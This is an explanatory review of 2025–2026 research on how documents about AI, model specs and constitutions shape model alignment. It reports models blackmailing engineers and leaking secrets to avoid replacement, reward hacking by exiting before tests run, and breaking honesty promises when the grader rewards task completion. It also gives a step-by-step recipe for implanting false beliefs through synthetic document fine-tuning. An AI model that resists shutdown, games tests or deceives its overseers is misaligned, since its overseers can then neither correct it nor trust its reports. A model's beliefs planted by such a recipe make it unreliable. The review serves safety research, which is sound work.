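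The second column matters more because a model could do well on the matching questions by remembering what the AI did in the documents about that situation. The score of 6 per cent on the other questions shows that the model had learned something more general, though Claude wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format.

Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models on the same 2.15 million conversations, including 150,000 about safety, and trained them further on pairs of better and worse responses. After this training, the models still differed widely. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary web text. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of the original training gave most of the benefit,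 and general ability fell by at most 4 percentage points across seven tests.

The results for documents about misaligned AI are harder to interpret. Training on these documents raised the rate of misaligned choices by 6 points on the matching questions and not at all on the others. After the later training, the model trained on them chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that familiarity with bad behaviour makes it easier for later training to suppress. The results are good evidence that text about AI affects how a model answers such questions, but they only weakly support the claim that stories about dangerous AI make the finished model dangerous.

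### What a scenario question can show

A base model that answers one of these questions is predicting what an AI assistant would do, which is how Tice and colleagues describe their test. The prediction is relevant because a chat model produces its behaviour by making similar predictions. Still, answering the question is closer to describing behaviour than to acting. The question names and explains both actions, whereas a model carrying out a task has to notice that it could do something harmful and then decide against it, which may mean failing the task. The Gemma models that worked out which button to press and then pressed another show that a model can give the right answer and still take the wrong action.

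A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, because each question has two options and the researchers presented them in both orders. The model trained on ordinary web text scored 45 per cent, which could mean that it predicts an AI will misbehave in some situations and not in others, or that it hardly distinguishes between the options. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI scored 51 per cent, which is also close to chance. The low scores of 9 and 6 per cent are much clearer evidence of a learned preference.

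OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the effects of the same documents on a stronger model, in more realistic settings. The researchers took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AI and another on 230,000 about misaligned AI. A third copy got neither set. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

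On the two-option questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than before. In chat tests, such as whether a model would deceive a user, the copies trained on the two opposite sets of documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third copy. The copy trained on documents about misaligned AI scored highest on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. When the models acted as agents, for instance by trying to pass impossible coding tests, their results did not differ significantly on average.

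If opposite documents have the same effect, the model cannot simply be imitating the AIs in them. The OpenAI researchers suggest that both sets made alignment more prominent to the model. They also warn that their 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few. Tice and colleagues used about 16 times as many in their main experiment, but they got most of the benefit from the last tenth of training, so quantity may not be the whole explanation. The reinforcement learning could also have overridden what the documents taught, since the models' behaviour on most of the chat tests kept improving as it went on.

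### The same demonstrations, different values

Documents may have more influence when they explain behaviour that the model is later trained to show. A model spec is a developer's document setting out how its models should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on many machine-written documents that discuss a spec, then on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour.

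In their simplest experiment, the researchers first trained two copies of a Llama model with 8 billion weights on different documents about an assistant's preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by a belief in affordability, and the other's by a fondness for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations in which an assistant stated those preferences. Someone could hold them because cream cheese is cheap, because it is associated with America, or simply as a matter of taste.

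After the same fine-tuning, the first copy preferred affordable items in areas such as art, fashion and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents must have caused the difference, since neither the cheese conversations nor the test questions could have. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly. The model apparently learned from the cheese conversations that it should act on the values in the documents.

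A more serious test puts a model in charge of a company's email. The model reads in the messages that the company may replace it, and it can prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. Li and colleagues wrote a spec that explains, among other things, how fear of termination can distort judgment. They trained two Qwen models with 32 billion weights on documents about the spec, then on ordinary conversations consistent with it. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5 and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3. Without the documents, fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning left the rates at 48 and 14 per cent.

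This test is better evidence of how a model behaves than a two-option question, because the model had to discover the opportunity and act through email. The spec did address the temptation in the test, although the fine-tuning conversations were nothing like the test. The benefit of the documents also depended on how much other training the model had. With enough fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them, taking close to zero harmful actions in both cases.

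Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing the spec. One version stated five rules, another added the reasons for them, and a third, about as long as the second, split them into more detailed rules. After training on the bare rules, Qwen2.5 misused a rule to justify a harmful action in 20 per cent of cases. The rate was 12 per cent with the detailed rules and 2 per cent with the reasons. Stating the reason for a rule makes it harder to misuse, because an interpretation that defeats the rule's purpose no longer fits the text.

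### Demonstrations with and without reasons

Anthropic has used similar methods on its commercial models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that began after Claude 4 models, in a fictional test, blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. All the figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

The researchers first tried to correct the harmful behaviour by training Claude Sonnet 4 on demonstrations of the right choice. They generated about 10,000 examples in which an assistant could have achieved its goal by unethical means but did not. Although the situations closely resembled those in the tests, this training only reduced the model's average rate of harmful choices from 22 to 15 per cent across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

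Kutasov and colleagues then generated new examples with an extra instruction, for instance to think carefully about the role of AI and to be open about uncertainty. They deleted the instruction before training. The assistant still made the right choice in every example, but it tended to discuss its values instead of ignoring the unethical option. Training on the best version reduced harmful choices to about 3 per cent. They conclude that the reasons mattered more than the actions. The instruction could also have changed other qualities of the responses, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the reasons.

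In the most efficient training set, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave a considered answer. The AI itself never faced a temptation. Three million tokens of this data did as well as 85 million tokens of the examples that resembled the test, which had lowered the rate to about 1 per cent. Much of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each answer using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the character and values that Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent.

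Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. In the best combination, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. This experiment started from a different stage of training, so the 65 per cent is not comparable with the earlier 22. The stories were not specifically about blackmail. The researchers think the stories work because a model falls back on expectations from pretraining when its safety training does not cover a situation. One piece of evidence for this is that Claude Sonnet 4 made more harmful choices when the AI in a test had a name other than Claude.

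The effect of Anthropic's constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning, whereas the effect of OpenAI's documents mostly faded outside the two-option questions. These results do not necessarily conflict, because Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which its documents also encouraged, while OpenAI's rewarded success at mathematics and coding. In addition, Anthropic's documents described a character and its values, while OpenAI's described choices in particular situations.

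A model could also learn to recite the constitution without adopting it. Models that recalled more of its contents tended to blackmail less, which is some evidence against this. But the models in that comparison had trained on different amounts of text, and more training could have improved both scores independently. Another result suggests the models had adopted only part of what they learned. They answered questions about values differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", and the difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

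Claude Opus 4.5 made no harmful choices in these tests. Kutasov and colleagues caution that the tests covered a limited set of situations and that the methods cannot replace suitable rewards in reinforcement learning. A model rewarded for cheating may learn to cheat regardless of what its training documents describe.

### Implanting a belief

Training on documents about Claude's character is an application of a more general method called synthetic document fine-tuning. EntiGraph and Active Reading also use machine-written documents, but they aim to teach a model what its sources already contain. Synthetic document fine-tuning can make a model treat a chosen claim as true even when its earlier training contradicts it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe it or not*, used these steps:

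1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with background and consequences.
2. Have a language model propose types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, and then ideas for each type. The model writes the documents, criticises them and revises them.
3. Put the same marker at the start of every document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the trained model tends to mention the claim in answers to unrelated questions.
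4. Fine-tune a chat model on the mixture with the usual next-token loss, leaving the marker out of the loss.

The description in the first step keeps the documents consistent. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, for example, the length of a year might change. Without a shared description, one document might include that change and another might not.

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, using 40,000 documents for each. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F. To test whether the model would use the claim, they had it write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the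 truth.

The trained model used most of the false claims in all three kinds of task. When the researchers told it that its fine-tuning had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, it agreed with the claims only slightly less. It usually kept to a claim through a four-turn debate in which Claude pointed out contradictions. In a separate test on a Qwen reasoning model, longer reasoning did not remove the beliefs either. When the researchers instead put a claim in the prompt of a model without this fine-tuning, the model used it in its work but often abandoned it when challenged.

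Models believed claims less firmly when the claims contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on documents about inverse-cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could distinguish the model's internal states for such claims from its states for true ones, which was harder for plausible claims. So this kind of belief comes in degrees, and a model can appear to believe a claim in one setting and reject it in another.

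The variety of the documents was a major reason the method worked. Fine-tuning on paraphrases of the original description worked less well, as in Yang and colleagues' EntiGraph experiment. A model can also learn to favour one source over another if its training includes evidence about which is right. Berglund and colleagues attributed conflicting descriptions of invented chatbots to two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. For some of the chatbots, they added unattributed descriptions that agreed with TechNews 75 per cent of the time. The model then gave TechNews's description of the other chatbots 92 per cent of the time. This test measured only what the model recalled, not how it behaved.

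The training can have side effects that ordinary tests don't detect. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that models trained on documents about a single false claim became worse at telling real people and places from invented ones, although their scores on three standard tests of ability did not change. As an alternative, they trained one model on documents about thousands of false claims, with the relevant claim in its prompt each time. This model learned to act on new claims in the same part of the prompt, but it gave them up more easily when users challenged it.

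### A belief that did not carry over

A model with a deeply held belief should also learn differently from later experience. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a coding model might make its program exit before the tests run. Earlier research had found that models that learn to reward hack can become misaligned in other ways, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety measures, but that this misalignment can stop spreading if the prompt during training states that reward hacking is acceptable. The model then apparently has less reason to learn that it is the kind of AI that breaks rules.

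Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether documents could give the same protection in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) in which reward hacking helps developers find and repair faults in their tests. The training succeeded on the kinds of test that Slocum and colleagues used. The model described reward hacking favourably, maintained this view in debate, and approved more of its own hacked answers.

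The researchers then used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. They combined ten measures of misaligned behaviour into one score. Untreated models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The models that had trained on the documents all did worse, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55. By contrast, stating in the prompt that cheating was acceptable kept the score close to that of models that had never learned to cheat.

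Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than remove an old one. Pretraining has presumably linked cheating with other bad behaviour, and the documents added a favourable view of cheating without breaking that link. The documents may have strengthened the link by mentioning cheating so often. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model on 19,000 documents that linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, which the model did not seem to associate already. After reinforcement learning had taught it to cheat, it judged actions this way more often when answering ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had much effect alone.

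This explanation also fits the cheese experiment, where the documents linked preferences and values that had no strong connection before. It is still tentative, because the two experiments differed in other ways besides whether the association was new. Jose and Stastny used one model and one set of coding problems, and trained only a small set of added weights. Their 200 million tokens are few compared with a pretraining corpus, and perhaps with what a company would use to teach a model its constitution. Still, the result shows that a model can pass every test of belief drawn from Slocum and colleagues' method and then learn the wrong lesson from later training, so a developer would need to test the model again after that training.

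### Stating what is rewarded and leaving out what models do

Most of the documents about AI conduct describe an AI doing something, so a model that later does the same might be imitating it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether a model acts on its beliefs about what earns a high score. The study's documents therefore state only what someone rewards or prefers, not how AI models respond. If the model changes its behaviour, it has to work out the response from what it has learned and what it is trying to achieve.

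Leaving out the behaviour was not enough. Suppose the documents state that an automatic grader gives higher marks to one style of code, and the model begins to write in that style. It may be optimising for high marks, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. The researchers saw this kind of inference in early trials, when they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then trained it on documents about an invented EU law that required a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, and followed it.

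They solved this by setting two parties against each other and training two copies of the model. In the documents for the first copy, the grader rewards X while users prefer Y. In the documents for the second, the grader rewards Y while users prefer X. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies do X:

gap = rate of X when the grader rewards X − rate of X when the grader rewards Y

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, one that follows users has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap near zero. Imitation should not produce a gap, because the documents contain no behaviour to imitate. A general emphasis on the topic should not produce one either, because both copies of the model read about the same two options. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it identified the correct party in tests on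 short Python tasks.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. In the documents, either the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

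| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents for the late version greatly changed its behaviour, although they described no AI that kept or broke a promise. This is strong evidence that a model can act on what it has learned from documents, not just repeat or imitate them. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the late version more responsive to this kind of information. The method's sensitivity varies, because the models sometimes failed to recall the documents while working, even after the researchers left out the marker and the ordinary web pages to make the claims more prominent.

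The late version already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it was trained on any of the documents, so they did not teach it to be dishonest. Documents stating that the grader rewarded honesty made it honest, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task completed. The model's behaviour depended on what it believed would earn a high score, but a developer who saw only the copy trained on those documents might conclude that it had come to value honesty.
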